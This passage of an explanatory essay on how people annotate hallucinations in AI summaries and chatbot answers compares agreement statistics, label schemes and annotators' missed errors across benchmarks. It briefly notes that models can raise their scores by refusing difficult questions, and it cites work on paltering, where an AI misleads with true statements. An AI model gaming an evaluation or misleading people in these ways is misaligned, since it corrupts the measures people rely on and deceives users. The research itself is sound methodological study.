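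Invented content is probably easier to agree on because an annotator can search for it. One DeFacto summary mentioned the television series *Planet Earth II*, which the article never named. A distorted statement often uses the source's own words, so the annotator has to compare how the two texts relate them. One TofuEval summary stated as fact that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves, but in the interview this was one speaker's opinion. An annotator who only checked whether somebody had said it would miss the error.

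Small changes of meaning were also hard to judge in the chatbot responses. One response replaced "consensus" with "unanimity". Chang and colleagues classed such changes as ambiguous errors, separate from the addition of a whole argument. Annotators agreed more on omitted arguments (alpha 0.73) than on added ones (0.60), perhaps because they could check the supplied arguments one by one.

Background knowledge makes it hard to tell a fair inference from an error. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two. A journalist who writes "President Obama" in the summary adds something the article does not state, and the researchers treat this as an intrinsic hallucination. The TofuEval rules, by contrast, exempt everyday common-sense knowledge. Annotators who follow such a rule still have to decide what everyone knows,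 and they may well disagree about people less famous than Obama.

### A sentence with two defensible verdicts

One TofuEval summary contains the sentence "The trial of Dr. Conrad is set to begin on Monday." According to the interview, the trial was due to resume on Monday. TofuEval labels the sentence "inconsistent" and classifies the error as a nuanced shift of meaning.

Suppose two annotators read the interview carefully and both notice the word "resume". The first rejects the sentence because "begin" implies that no hearing has taken place yet, which would mislead readers about the stage of the trial. The second accepts it because it tells readers when the court will next sit, and Monday is correct.

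The annotators disagree about how much a paraphrase may change the meaning. Under the TofuEval guideline, a sentence is consistent if the document states or implies it. A strict reading favours the first annotator, because a trial that resumes has already begun. But summaries always lose some detail, and the guideline does not specify which losses matter. Requiring annotators to judge the literal wording would settle how to label this sentence, but it would also make many harmless paraphrases count as errors.

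Marking words adds another source of disagreement. Suppose that in the same 11-word sentence, annotator A marks "begin", annotator B marks "set to begin", and annotator C marks nothing.

| Pair | Verdict on the sentence | Words labelled alike | Cohen's kappa for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both reject it | 9 of 11 (82%) | 0.42 |
| A and C | They disagree | 10 of 11 (91%) | 0 |

Annotators A and B found the same mistake, but their labels match on fewer words than those of A and C, who disagree about whether there is a mistake. Kappa is higher for A and B than for A and C, as it should be, but it is still only moderate.

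### Error types and boundaries

FRANK's kappa of 0.39 for error types covers only sentences that all three crowdworkers had rejected, so disagreement over whether a sentence contained an error did not lower it. The workers chose from seven types, plus "other". In one of the paper's examples, the source text says that the FDA, the US regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year. The summary reads, "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019."

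If a summary wrongly says that a COVID-19 vaccine was approved, Pagnoni and colleagues class this as an entity error when replacing "COVID-19" with "Ebola" would make the sentence true. An annotator could also call it a predicate error, because no COVID-19 vaccine had been approved and so the verb is wrong. The error type depends on which correction the annotator has in mind, and a false sentence can often be corrected in more than one way.

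Sometimes, however, annotators agree more on the type of an error than on whether there is one. In TofuEval, Fleiss's kappa for error types reached 0.78 after four pilot rounds, well above the 0.42 and 0.34 for whether a sentence was inconsistent. The annotators who assigned the types had helped to design them. They also had a written explanation of what was wrong with each sentence, so they could skip most of the diagnosis that FRANK's crowdworkers had to do.

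Even when annotators agree on the facts, they can disagree about where an error starts and ends. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined Chinese chatbot answers from Mu-SHROOM, a collection in which annotators had marked hallucinated spans. In one answer, the majority label covered only the first two of the three characters in the word for "producer". In others, a percentage sign or closing bracket was labelled as hallucinated in one place but not in another.

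The researchers had 40 participants correct 150 of these answers directly, with four people working on each answer. They treated any text a participant deleted as hallucinated, so nobody had to decide where an error began and ended. Average agreement on tokens (words or pieces of words) was 0.76, compared with 0.46 for the original span marking. On average, all the rewriters of an answer deleted the same 157 tokens, while all the span markers agreed on only 30.

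The comparison favours rewriting but does not isolate its effect, because the rewriters were different people from the span markers and used Google or GPT-4o instead of Wikipedia. Neither figure corrects for chance. The 0.46 is also oddly low, since people marking tokens at random at the same rate would agree at least half the time. Either the original annotators marked very different amounts of text from each other, or the calculation left out tokens that nobody marked.

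Deletions are also an imperfect record of errors. One participant corrected the title of a director's first film and also deleted the next sentence, which was about a prize won by the film the chatbot had wrongly named. The correction made that sentence irrelevant, but an annotator marking errors span by span might have found it true.

Some disputes remained after the method changed. For example, the rewriters disagreed over whether to correct the Chinese spelling of a Russian director's name, because the question and the answer spelled it differently.

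### Sentences that make no sense

Older summarisation systems sometimes produced sentences too incoherent to check. In a pilot study for *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), crowdworkers often disagreed on whether sentences such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday" were faithful. One reader might reject this sentence because a club cannot beat itself, while another might overlook the repeated name and check the score.

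Durmus and colleagues responded by splitting the judgement into steps. Five workers first decided, without seeing the article, whether a sentence was meaningful or nonsensical. Workers judged whether a sentence was faithful to the article only if at least four of the five had found it meaningful. Those who judged a sentence unfaithful then said whether its information was missing from the article or conflicted with it.

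Even after this filter, workers agreed poorly on the remaining sentences. For systems trained on XSum, 70% to 72% of workers sided with the majority on faithfulness. If five people judged each sentence, as in the first step, random answers with the same overall mix of labels would give about 70%. For three of the four systems trained on CNN/DailyMail, 76% to 77% sided with the majority, compared with 72% to 75% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that errors are harder to catch in summaries that reword their source more heavily. The figures support this only weakly, because agreement was close to chance in both collections.

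Studies also differ in how they treat incomprehensible sentences. FRANK has an error type for sentences whose grammar makes them meaningless, and it counts them as not factual. The GenAudit proofreaders set incomprehensible sentences aside, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. A system that often produces such sentences would therefore have a higher error rate under FRANK's rules than under GenAudit's.

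### Misapplied instructions

TofuEval offers the most direct evidence about why annotators disagree, because its annotators had to write an explanation for every sentence they rejected. Tang and colleagues read these explanations and found that most disagreements arose because one annotator had rejected a sentence for a reason unrelated to whether it was faithful to the dialogue, such as the summary being incomplete or the sentence not addressing the requested topic.

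These annotators answered a different question from the one the researchers had asked. The task may have encouraged this, since the same people also rated each summary's relevance to its topic. Further training raised agreement, and the researchers found it easier to improve agreement on faithfulness than on relevance because they could see from the explanations where an annotator's reasoning or the guidelines had gone wrong.

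The team then reviewed the explanations, without knowing which model had written each summary, and removed the false alarms. The published kappas of 0.42 and 0.34 measure agreement before this review, so they probably understate the quality of the final labels.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The measurements in the table do not reliably rank the datasets by label quality, although XSum scores highest and DeFacto's intrinsic errors lowest. Pagnoni and colleagues make a similar comparison between FRANK's 91% agreement with the majority and the average of 76.7% from *FEQA*. With three annotators and two labels, at least two must agree, so the figure cannot fall below 67%, whereas with five annotators it can fall to 60%. FRANK's labels are probably more consistent, but the difference between the percentages exaggerates the gap.

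The 91% average is also less reassuring than it sounds. Each sentence contributes either 100% or 67% to it, so the three crowdworkers must have split two to one on about 27% of sentences.

Comparing annotation units across studies can reverse a pattern that holds within them. The word-level kappas for XSum are higher than FRANK's sentence-level kappa, even though annotators marking words can also disagree about where an error starts and ends. Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators through two pilot studies and used only one-sentence summaries, while many of the FRANK summaries had several sentences. Any of these differences could outweigh the effect of the unit.

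Suggestions from software can also raise agreement. About 4% of the words in the GenAudit summaries were wrong, and at that rate a kappa of 0.63 means that the second proofreader changed about 64% of the words the first had changed. But both saw the same edits suggested by the GenAudit tool, whose correct suggestions covered 40% of the wrong words. If both proofreaders accepted all of these, and the summaries they both labelled were typical, the second changed only about 40% of the other words the first had changed.

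Agreement also depends on how researchers choose items. Amatya and colleagues drew half their claims from those an automatic checker had accepted and half from those it had rejected. Rare errors therefore lowered kappa less than they might have in ordinary answers, but the sample probably contained a larger share of doubtful claims.

### Evidence for the three views

Better protocols have improved agreement within single studies. In a FRANK pilot, annotators agreed less when rating whole summaries than when labelling sentences, and in TofuEval better training and clearer guidelines raised agreement. These results suggest that many low figures reflect tasks that could still be improved, but they do not show that a better protocol would make agreement on distorted content as high as agreement on invented content. The DeFacto crowdworkers had passed a test of three real tasks, with definitions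 of both kinds of error, yet a second annotator confirmed few reports of distortion.

The split over "begin" and "resume" supports the view that disagreement is informative, since a reader could learn from it that the summary is right about the date but misleading about the stage of the trial. A reader would learn nothing like this from the objection of an annotator who thought that incomplete summaries were unfaithful. A soft label would record both cases the same way, as an objection from one of two annotators, so researchers who want to preserve disagreement about faithfulness need the annotators' reasons as well as their labels.

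The results on the 300 claims are the most relevant to the view that labels should stay open to challenge. The automatic checker matched the two researchers' consensus on 84% of claims (kappa 0.65), while the researchers matched each other on 78% (kappa 0.50). This comparison may favor the checker, because claims on which two people agree tend to be easier. Where the researchers agreed, they confirmed 97% of the checker's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The checker would therefore be useful for flagging labels to review, but many of its flags would be wrong.

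TofuEval's second review of its human annotators' first-pass labels could correct only false alarms, meaning sentences that an annotator had wrongly rejected. Annotators wrote explanations only for the sentences they rejected, so the reviewers had nothing to read for a sentence that an annotator had wrongly accepted.

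## Whether partly true and misleading claims need more than two labels

Two annotators can understand a claim in the same way, look at the same evidence and still disagree about whether to call it an error, because some claims are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. Several kinds of claim resist a yes or no:

- Some are true but leave out context that readers need. In 1941 an Oxford policeman with a severe infection began to recover within days of receiving penicillin. A chatbot that stops there gives the wrong impression, because the supply ran out and he died.
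- Some are right in substance but wrong in a detail, such as the statement that Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in 1929. He noticed it in 1928.
- Some are too general. Penicillin cures many bacterial infections, but some bacteria resist it.
- Some are unsupported yet harmless, as when a summary adds that Fleming was Scottish and the article never mentions it.
- Some are impossible to check. Niwa and colleagues give the example that Japan's government allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for international students. Without a standard for "large", no evidence can settle the matter. If the claim gave the figure, annotators could check it as usual.

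### One answer, four error rates

Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims about penicillin. Six are true, and one, that penicillin cures flu, is false. The claim that Fleming noticed the effect in 1929 is partly true. The claims that the policeman began to recover and that penicillin cures bacterial infections are misleading. Even if all the annotators agree on these labels, the error rate depends on which labels count as errors.

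| What counts as an error | Errors in ten claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 1 | 10% |
| False and partly true claims | 2 | 20% |
| False, partly true and misleading claims | 4 | 40% |
| False claims in full, the three intermediate claims as half an error each | 2.5 | 25% |

In the table, a wrong year counts as a worse error than a misleading omission. A researcher who took the opposite view would count the false and misleading claims and get 30%.

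Counting intermediate claims as half an error avoids having to classify each one as true or false, but the resulting rate is harder to interpret. The 25% is not the share of claims that are false, since an answer with five partly true claims and no false ones would get the same rate.

Researchers do use half weights. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe a comparison of systems that answer questions with citations. Assessors judged whether the first passage cited for a sentence supported all of it, part of it or none of it, and these labels scored 1, 0.5 and 0. The language model GPT-4o judged the same pairs of sentences and passages. For the 6,742 pairs that people judged without seeing the model's label, the published counts give these rates:

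| What counts as unsupported | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Partial support and no support | 59% | 54% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |
| No support in full, partial support as half | 47% | 36% |

The human rate is close to GPT-4o's if partial support counts as a failure, and almost twice as high if it does not. Although the totals in the top row are similar, the human and GPT-4o labels matched on only 56% of the pairs.

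### Graded labels in FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, make a case for more than two labels. They collected summaries by ten language models of the time and concentrated on those that divided automatic detectors. Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages and chose a label for each:

- A benign hallucination clearly goes beyond the source, but general knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or even welcome it.
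- A questionable passage is one that some people would call a hallucination and others would not.
- An unwanted hallucination is a clear one that is not benign.

A summary with no marked passages counted as consistent. Any other summary received the most serious label given to any of its passages, on a scale from "benign" (mildest) to "unwanted" (most serious).

| Labels compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
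|---|---|
| Consistent and unwanted | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign, against unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, against questionable, against unwanted | 0.58 |

Bao and colleagues argue that the drop in agreement shows how subjective borderline cases are, and that this justifies giving them their own labels. The drop does suggest that people disagree about these cases, but it does not show that annotators can reliably sort them into "benign" and "questionable". The researchers themselves report low agreement on both labels and call for a better taxonomy.

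All three figures also measure agreement after discussion. In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, alpha was as low as 0. The team encouraged annotators to keep a label if they were confident in it, so the later agreement is not just conformity. But the figures don't measure how often another group of experts would independently choose the same labels.

The hallucination rates give a stronger reason to keep the extra labels.

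| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (joint 7th) |

In 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, the worst problem was a benign hallucination. A reader who welcomes background information could reasonably prefer this model, while a reader who needs strict summaries of legal documents might need a different one. Neither could tell which model suits them from a single "hallucinated" label.

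The change at the top of the ranking means little, because the percentages correspond to 61 summaries per model and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo are one to three summaries apart at every threshold. The rates are also much higher than they would be for ordinary summaries, because the team selected difficult ones.

Another weakness of FaithBench is that its scale mixes how a reader would react to an addition ("benign") with how unsure people are that it is an addition at all ("questionable"). An annotator may think a passage is harmless and also doubt whether it goes beyond the source. Because the scale ranks "questionable" as worse than "benign", a summary can get a worse label for a harmless passage that might be an addition than for one that clearly is.

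### The case for two labels

More labels give annotators more ways to disagree. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) built a collection of short chatbot answers in four languages and had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 label every claim in them, using extracts from Wikipedia. At first they allowed a neutral label for information that was ambiguous or irrelevant to the question. The models rarely chose it, but the team found it was the "root cause of most disagreements", so they dropped it and had the models label everything again as correct or incorrect.

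Considerable disagreement remained with two labels. Kappa was 0.753 between the two models and 0.797 between two people who labelled a sample of 511 claims. Dentan and colleagues concluded that many claims were ambiguous even for humans. They then removed every answer in which the models disagreed on any claim, which cut the collection from 34,145 claims to 20,751. On a sample of the remaining answers, kappa between the two people was 0.922.

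The researchers describe this filter as a replacement for the neutral label. Most of the documented rise in human agreement therefore came from removing difficult answers, and the paper does not report what agreement was before they dropped the label. The filter makes sense for a collection meant to test detectors on clear cases, but the remaining answers are not typical of what the models wrote. According to the published totals, the removed answers contained 8.5 claims on average, twice as many as the answers that were kept.

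With only two labels, annotators must also choose how to label statements that are neither correct nor incorrect. Under the *MUCH* guidelines, they label a refusal to answer as correct because it introduces no hallucination. Refusing difficult questions can therefore improve a model's score, as it can in *FActScore*.

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, also attribute low agreement to intermediate options. Their annotators read two summaries of an article and chose the more faithful one, or called the two equally factual or equally non-factual. Fleiss's kappa was 0.31 on 50 items that three people labelled, and 0.62 on those where all three chose a winner.

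The higher figure does not measure agreement without the "equal" options. It appears to come from the pairs on which all three annotators had picked a winner, not from a new round of labelling with fewer options. Those pairs probably had the clearest differences, so people would agree on them more often under any set of labels. Pairs without a clear winner were common, with annotators choosing an "equal" option for 37% and 42% of pairs in the main comparisons.

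Cao and colleagues also attribute some of the disagreement to annotators who called two summaries equally non-factual when both contained errors, although the guidelines required choosing the one with fewer. Clearer instructions might have raised agreement without removing any options.

### Removing disagreement or hiding it

Suppose annotator A thinks the claim about the policeman is true, and annotator B thinks it is misleading because it omits his death. The team then removes the "misleading" label. If the new guidelines say that misleading claims count as true, both annotators write "true". If the guidelines don't mention misleading claims, B may write "false", which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. In both cases, A and B still disagree about whether the omission matters.

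Dropping a label can remove real disagreement if the label caused it. The neutral label in *MUCH* covered both ambiguous and irrelevant information, which are different enough that annotators could easily have applied it inconsistently. To find out whether they did, researchers would need the same people to label the same claims under both schemes and explain their choices. Neither *MUCH* nor the summary comparison includes such a test.

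People can still agree closely when the labels include an intermediate one. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares two ways of giving a language model access to documents. An automatic scorer labelled cited claims as supported, partially supported or worse, and two people checked a sample of 100. They agreed on 94 claims (kappa 0.81), with one labelling 78 as supported and the other 82. The scorer, as first run, labelled only 32 as supported, mainly because it drew the line between full and partial support more strictly than they did.

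### Turning a scale into two labels

Researchers often need two labels even when the original annotators used more. *TRUE* (2022) converts 11 collections into a common format that labels every text as either consistent or inconsistent with its source. In one of them, SummEval, three experts and five crowdworkers rated the consistency of each of 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. *TRUE* counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5, and 81.6% of the summaries met this standard.

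Under this rule, a summary that the experts rated 5, 5 and 4 gets the same label as one they rated 1, 1 and 1, and an error detector loses as much credit for accepting the first as for accepting the second. *TRUE* applies a different rule to FRANK, where it uses the majority vote on each sentence, so one dissenting annotator cannot get a summary labeled inconsistent, as one dissenting expert can in SummEval.

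Several of the collections had a separate label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. *TRUE* converts this label to "inconsistent" as well. In one dialogue collection, this puts generic and off-topic replies in the same category as contradictions. The conversion suits a strict test of faithfulness but not a test of factuality.

The choice of how many labels to use can affect many claims. JSFactCheckBench, the Japanese benchmark by Niwa and colleagues, has 929 supported claims, 250 refuted claims and 559 that the evidence did not settle, excluding statements that nobody could verify in principle.

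| Treatment of the 559 unsettled claims | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as claims but not as errors | 14% |
| Leave them out | 21% |
| Count them as errors, as *TRUE* does | 47% |

*TRUE* defends two labels on practical grounds. They make results comparable across tasks and match the decision many users face, which is whether to keep or discard a text. The paper, published in 2022, also argues that text generators were still at an early stage, and that machine translation researchers adopted detailed error labels only after years of progress had made coarse ones insufficient. By the same reasoning, detailed labels should become more useful as models improve and their errors become subtler.

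*TRUE* allows detailed labels but asks people who collect them to publish a rule for converting them into two. This compromise is sensible because later users can merge detailed labels but cannot recover them from a yes or no. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) uses such detail from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked unsupported passages and flagged some of them as implicitly true. The main analysis counts the flagged passages as errors, and a second analysis leaves them out, so readers can check whether the conclusions depend on that choice.

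### Severity and importance

A more detailed scale can show a claim's severity, meaning how wrong or misleading it is, but not its importance, meaning how much the answer to the user's question depends on it. Giving the wrong year for Fleming's discovery of penicillin is a minor slip in an answer about what penicillin treats, but it makes the answer wrong if the user asked when he discovered it.

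*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) finds that existing factuality scores are insensitive to errors in key information and suggests giving important claims more weight, but states that it is unclear where the weights should come from. If the false claim about flu counted three times as much as each of the others, the strictest rate in the penicillin example would rise from 10% to 25% (3 out of 12), but nothing in the answer shows that three is the right weight.

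Niwa and colleagues avoid choosing weights by reporting separate results for different kinds of claim. A main claim answers the question at least in part, and a supplementary claim adds related information. Annotators tell them apart by asking whether the claim would work as an answer on its own. For the question "What is the capital of Japan?", "It is Tokyo" is a main claim, "It became the capital in 1869" is supplementary, and "Osaka is famous for its food culture" is irrelevant. In the benchmark, 25% of claims are main, 65% are supplementary and 9% are irrelevant.

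The distinction seems easier to apply than many judgements of severity. Two people relabelled 50 claims to validate the benchmark, and both matched its importance label for 96% of them. The main difficulty is that an importance label depends on both the question and the claim, so researchers cannot reuse it when the same claim appears in an answer to a different question.

Annotators refuted 14% of main claims and 14% of supplementary claims. The distinction mattered more when the researchers tested six language models as fact-checkers. Given the full text of the relevant page, all six were less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three of them. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but it scored 67.0% on main claims, behind three other models. The overall score mostly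 reflects accuracy on supplementary claims because they are more than twice as common.

### Misleading and uncheckable statements

Severity is harder to label, especially when a text misleads without stating anything false. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) studies systems that turn structured data, such as weather records and phone specifications, into text. It divides problems in the text into four categories: incorrect facts, which contradict the data; statements that can't be checked; misleading statements; and other problems, such as poor style.

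One of their examples describes a person who "used to be a popular Indian television actor". The data list the person's occupation as television actor but contain nothing about popularity, so "popular" cannot be checked. "Used to be" is misleading because it suggests that the person has died or stopped acting.

The three researchers independently marked errors in 240 texts. Alpha for the number of errors they found in each text varied greatly between categories:

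| Type of error | Alpha for errors per text | Alpha for average errors per system |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.549 | 0.810 |
| Not checkable | 0.530 | 0.498 |
| Misleading | 0.033 | −0.072 |

The annotators agreed moderately on which statements the data could not confirm, but hardly better than chance on which were misleading. The gap is unlikely to be due only to misleading statements being fairly rare, though rarity does lower alpha. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the team's two LLM judges, found uncheckable statements in fewer texts than it found misleading ones, yet the human annotators agreed far more about uncheckable statements.

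The LLM judges did not agree on these categories either. In the same texts, GPT-5.1 marked 35 passages as misleading and 80 as uncheckable, while Gemini marked 95 as misleading and 25 as uncheckable. A developer who switched from GPT-5.1 to Gemini would see the number of misleading passages almost triple without any change in the texts.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as a separate type of problem. In a study with 300 people, participants agreed with an AI judge's verdicts on paltering 92% of the time. They saw the judge's reasoning before they answered, so the figure measures how acceptable they found an explanation. It is not directly comparable with the much lower agreement that Song and colleagues report for a similar category, because their annotators had to find the misleading passages for themselves.

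A "misleading" label is therefore weak evidence if it comes without a reason. Annotators could write down the false belief a reader would form and the fact that would correct it. For the claim about the policeman, the false belief is that he survived, and the correction is that he died after the penicillin ran out. A reviewer can check that fact and then decide whether the omission matters for the question.

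## How many errors annotators miss in long outputs

Agreement figures cannot reveal errors that every annotator misses, and they even rise when annotators miss the same ones.

Suppose an answer has 100 sections, 20 of which contain an error. Two annotators each find four of the errors and flag no correct sections.

| | Both find the same four | Each finds a different four |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 100% | 92% |
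| Cohen's kappa | 1 | −0.04 |
| Errors that at least one of them finds | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

In both columns, each annotator has a recall of 20% (they mark 20% of the errors present) and a precision of 100% (everything they mark is an error). A researcher who chose between the two pairs by kappa would pick the pair that together found half as many errors as the other.

Measuring annotators' recall requires a more complete list of errors than the one they produced. Researchers have built such lists by having someone else search the same text and by planting errors in the text.

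### The MDHJudgments study

Cecil and Freedman searched the same text again. Their collection, MDHJudgments, contains 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Three models wrote the answers, and for 140 of them the researchers had told the model to insert a factual error. The labelling had four steps:

1. Twenty first-pass annotators (eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers) shared out the answers. They rated each answer as a whole and then went through it section by section. Answers had eight sections on average.
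2. GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, looked for errors in the sections that contained claims.
3. The researchers collected 834 sections in which something pointed to an error. Annotators had disagreed about 402 of these, and only the LLM judge had flagged another 389. Most of the other 43 were sections where an error should have been inserted but nobody had found one.
4. A general practitioner and a fact-checker each reviewed every one of the 834 sections. The doctors answered from what they already knew, and the fact-checkers had to look for published evidence. Both also read the comments that the annotators and the LLM judge had written.

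The first-pass labels had 85% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.15. The annotators were unanimous on 1,339 sections and marked an error in only six of them.

The doctors found errors in 692 of the 834 sections. Of the 834, 389 were in the pool only because the LLM judge had flagged them, and no first-pass annotator had marked an error in any of them. Even if the doctors found errors in all of the other 445 sections, they must also have found errors in at least 247 of the 389.

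| Labels being scored | Reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual first-pass annotators | Medical experts | 87% | 21% |
| Individual first-pass annotators | Fact-checkers | 75% | 20% |
| LLM judge | Medical experts | 90% | 71% |
| LLM judge | Fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |
| LLM judge | Unanimous first-pass labels | 2% | 83% |

First-pass annotators were usually right when they marked an error, but the absence of a mark was only weak evidence that a section was correct. The judge's precision is only 2% in the last row because the unanimous labels contain just six errors, so almost everything the judge flagged counted as a false alarm.

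In fresh runs, whose flags had not contributed to the pool, GPT-5's median recall was 67% against the medical experts and 74% against the fact-checkers. Gemini 3.5 Flash's was 59% and 65%. All four figures are still about three times the recall of an individual annotator.

Ratings of whole answers reflected even fewer of the errors. Most of the longer answers that received the highest accuracy rating contained at least one section with an error. When every section of a one- or two-section answer was wrong, the most common rating was still "accurate". These results support labelling smaller units, but the annotators also missed most of the errors when they worked by section.

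### How far to trust the 21%

Some features of the study could make true recall lower than 21%, and others could make it higher.

Recall could be lower because the pool contained only sections where something suggested an error. Nobody reviewed a random sample of the rest, so a section normally counts as correct if both the annotators and GPT-5 missed its error.

It could be higher because the reviewers may have accepted too many errors. The doctors found an error in 65% of cases on first reading and in 85% after reading the comments. The form had asked them to answer the second time "assuming the comments are correct", so the 20-point increase doesn't confirm that the comments were correct. Before the first reading, the instructions had also said that earlier reviewers had identified errors in the excerpts.

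Wrong suggestions can mislead even trained doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI product. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

A rough limit on the comments' effect comes from assuming that none of the errors the doctors added after reading them were real, and that no first-pass annotator had flagged any of those sections. The number of errors would then fall by about a quarter, and recall would rise from 21% to about 27%.

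The two groups also used different definitions of an error. The guidelines told first-pass annotators that they did not need to verify citations, whereas the doctors could count a non-existent publication as a minor error. Of the sections where the doctors found an error, 21% had at least one comment about a citation and 22% had at least one about missing information. Some of the errors the annotators missed were therefore outside their task. The reference also includes errors that the doctors considered too minor to matter, which made up 30% of their first judgements, compared with 35% for errors that would hinder the patient.

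Finally, the reviewers often disagreed. Two doctors gave the same verdict on 81% of the 114 sections that both saw (alpha 0.05), and two fact-checkers on 67% of 203 (alpha about 0.15). Errors were very common in the pool, which lowers alpha just as very rare errors do. But the fact-checkers still disagreed on a third of the sections they shared, so the correct verdict on many sections is uncertain.

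The first-pass labels also provide a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers. If two annotators work independently and mark only real errors, the share of one annotator's marks that the other also made estimates the other's recall. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. In MDHJudgments, a second annotator also made between 21% and 23% of the first one's marks, depending on how much weight sections with many annotators get.

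This estimate is close to the 21% from adjudication, but its assumptions could bias it in either direction. True recall would be higher if many of the marks were false alarms, and lower if some errors are easy for everyone and others hard for everyone. Still, the low overlap is hard to explain if annotators were finding most of the errors and marking little else. I trust "well under half" more than any exact figure.

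### Missed errors in other collections

Cecil and Freedman ran the same LLM judge on MedExpert, an existing collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and the mental health of young adults, in which specialists had marked the errors. Doctors then reviewed 65 sections that the judge had flagged and the specialists had not, and found an error in 51 (78%).

MedExpert set out to label errors that could cause clinical harm, so some of these errors may have been outside its scope. One concerned the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor takes fluid from around the foetus. Another was about how much bleeding is normal afterwards, which could matter a great deal. The check also covered 59 sections where the specialists had marked an error and the judge had not, and the doctors upheld 32 of those (54%). The sample shows that MedExpert's labels omit real errors, but not how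 many, because the researchers reviewed only some of the disagreements.

Annotators seem to miss fewer errors in short texts. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) revises the labels of DeFacto, a collection of one-sentence news summaries. The researchers asked a language model to propose as many errors as it could, then accepted or rejected each one. The number of labeled errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. If all the additions are right, the original labels covered at most 76% of the errors. Two annotators who both checked 150 of the examples agreed on 88% of their verdicts, with a kappa of 0.73.

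Annotators also show high precision and low recall in tasks unrelated to factual errors. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what a remark reveals about the speaker, such as being vegetarian, across more than 10,000 items. An expert later reviewed the items on which the annotators and a language model had disagreed. On these items, the original labels had precision above 0.9 for eight of nine attributes, but recall was often around 0.5. Recall on the full set would be higher, since the review concentrated on disputed items.

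Annotators can also mark correct text as wrong. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowdworkers marked errors in short highlights of longer descriptions. Only 24% passed the attention checks. When experts inspected a sample of the marked passages, slightly more than half contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers who could not quickly find a piece of information in a long source marked it as wrong. A hallucination rate based on such labels could be too high, so we cannot assume that human labels always undercount errors.

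### Correcting a reported error rate

If a study reports the share of sections that annotators flagged, its readers can estimate the true share, provided they know the annotators' precision and recall. The number of correctly flagged sections is the number of flags times precision. It is also the number of true errors times recall. Setting the two equal gives:

true error rate ≈ flagged rate × precision / recall

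If annotators have a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.21, a reported error rate of 5% implies a true rate of 5% × 0.87 / 0.21, or about 21%. With the fact-checkers' figures (0.75 and 0.20), the estimate is 19%. Annotators flagged about 8% of sections in MDHJudgments on average, which implies that about a third contained an error. That share is a poor guide to chatbots in general because the researchers had asked for errors in some of the answers.

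The formula is easy to misuse, because precision depends on how common errors are. An annotator who wrongly flags a fixed share of correct sections will produce mostly false alarms in a text with almost no errors. In MDHJudgments, the false alarms amount to roughly 1.5% of the correct sections. A version that holds this rate constant instead of precision is:

true error rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

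| Reported rate | True rate if precision stays at 87% | True rate if the false-alarm rate stays at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 3% |
| 5% | 21% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 44% |

The two versions agree fairly well for moderate error rates but differ widely for low ones. If a good model has a reported error rate of 2%, the true rate could be close to that or four times as high, and nobody can tell which without measuring false alarms on that model's output.

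Recall measured in one study may not hold in another, either. The first formula gives an impossible 104% for a reported rate of 25%, so annotators in a study with that rate must have had higher recall or lower precision. The 21% recall comes from long medical answers that annotators read without a list of claims to check. It would be a poor guide to *FActScore*, for example, where annotators judged one short fact at a time.

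Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the error rates themselves. If annotators miss the same share of every system's errors, the rates are all too low but the ranking is still correct, and Cecil and Freedman still consider incomplete benchmarks useful for comparing systems. The ranking can be wrong when annotators miss a larger share of one system's errors than another's. Suppose system A makes errors in 20% of sections and annotators catch 30% of them, while system B makes subtler errors in 25% of sections and annotators catch 15%. Ignoring false alarms, A's reported rate is 6% and B's is just under 4%, so the worse system appears better.

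### What voting does to recall

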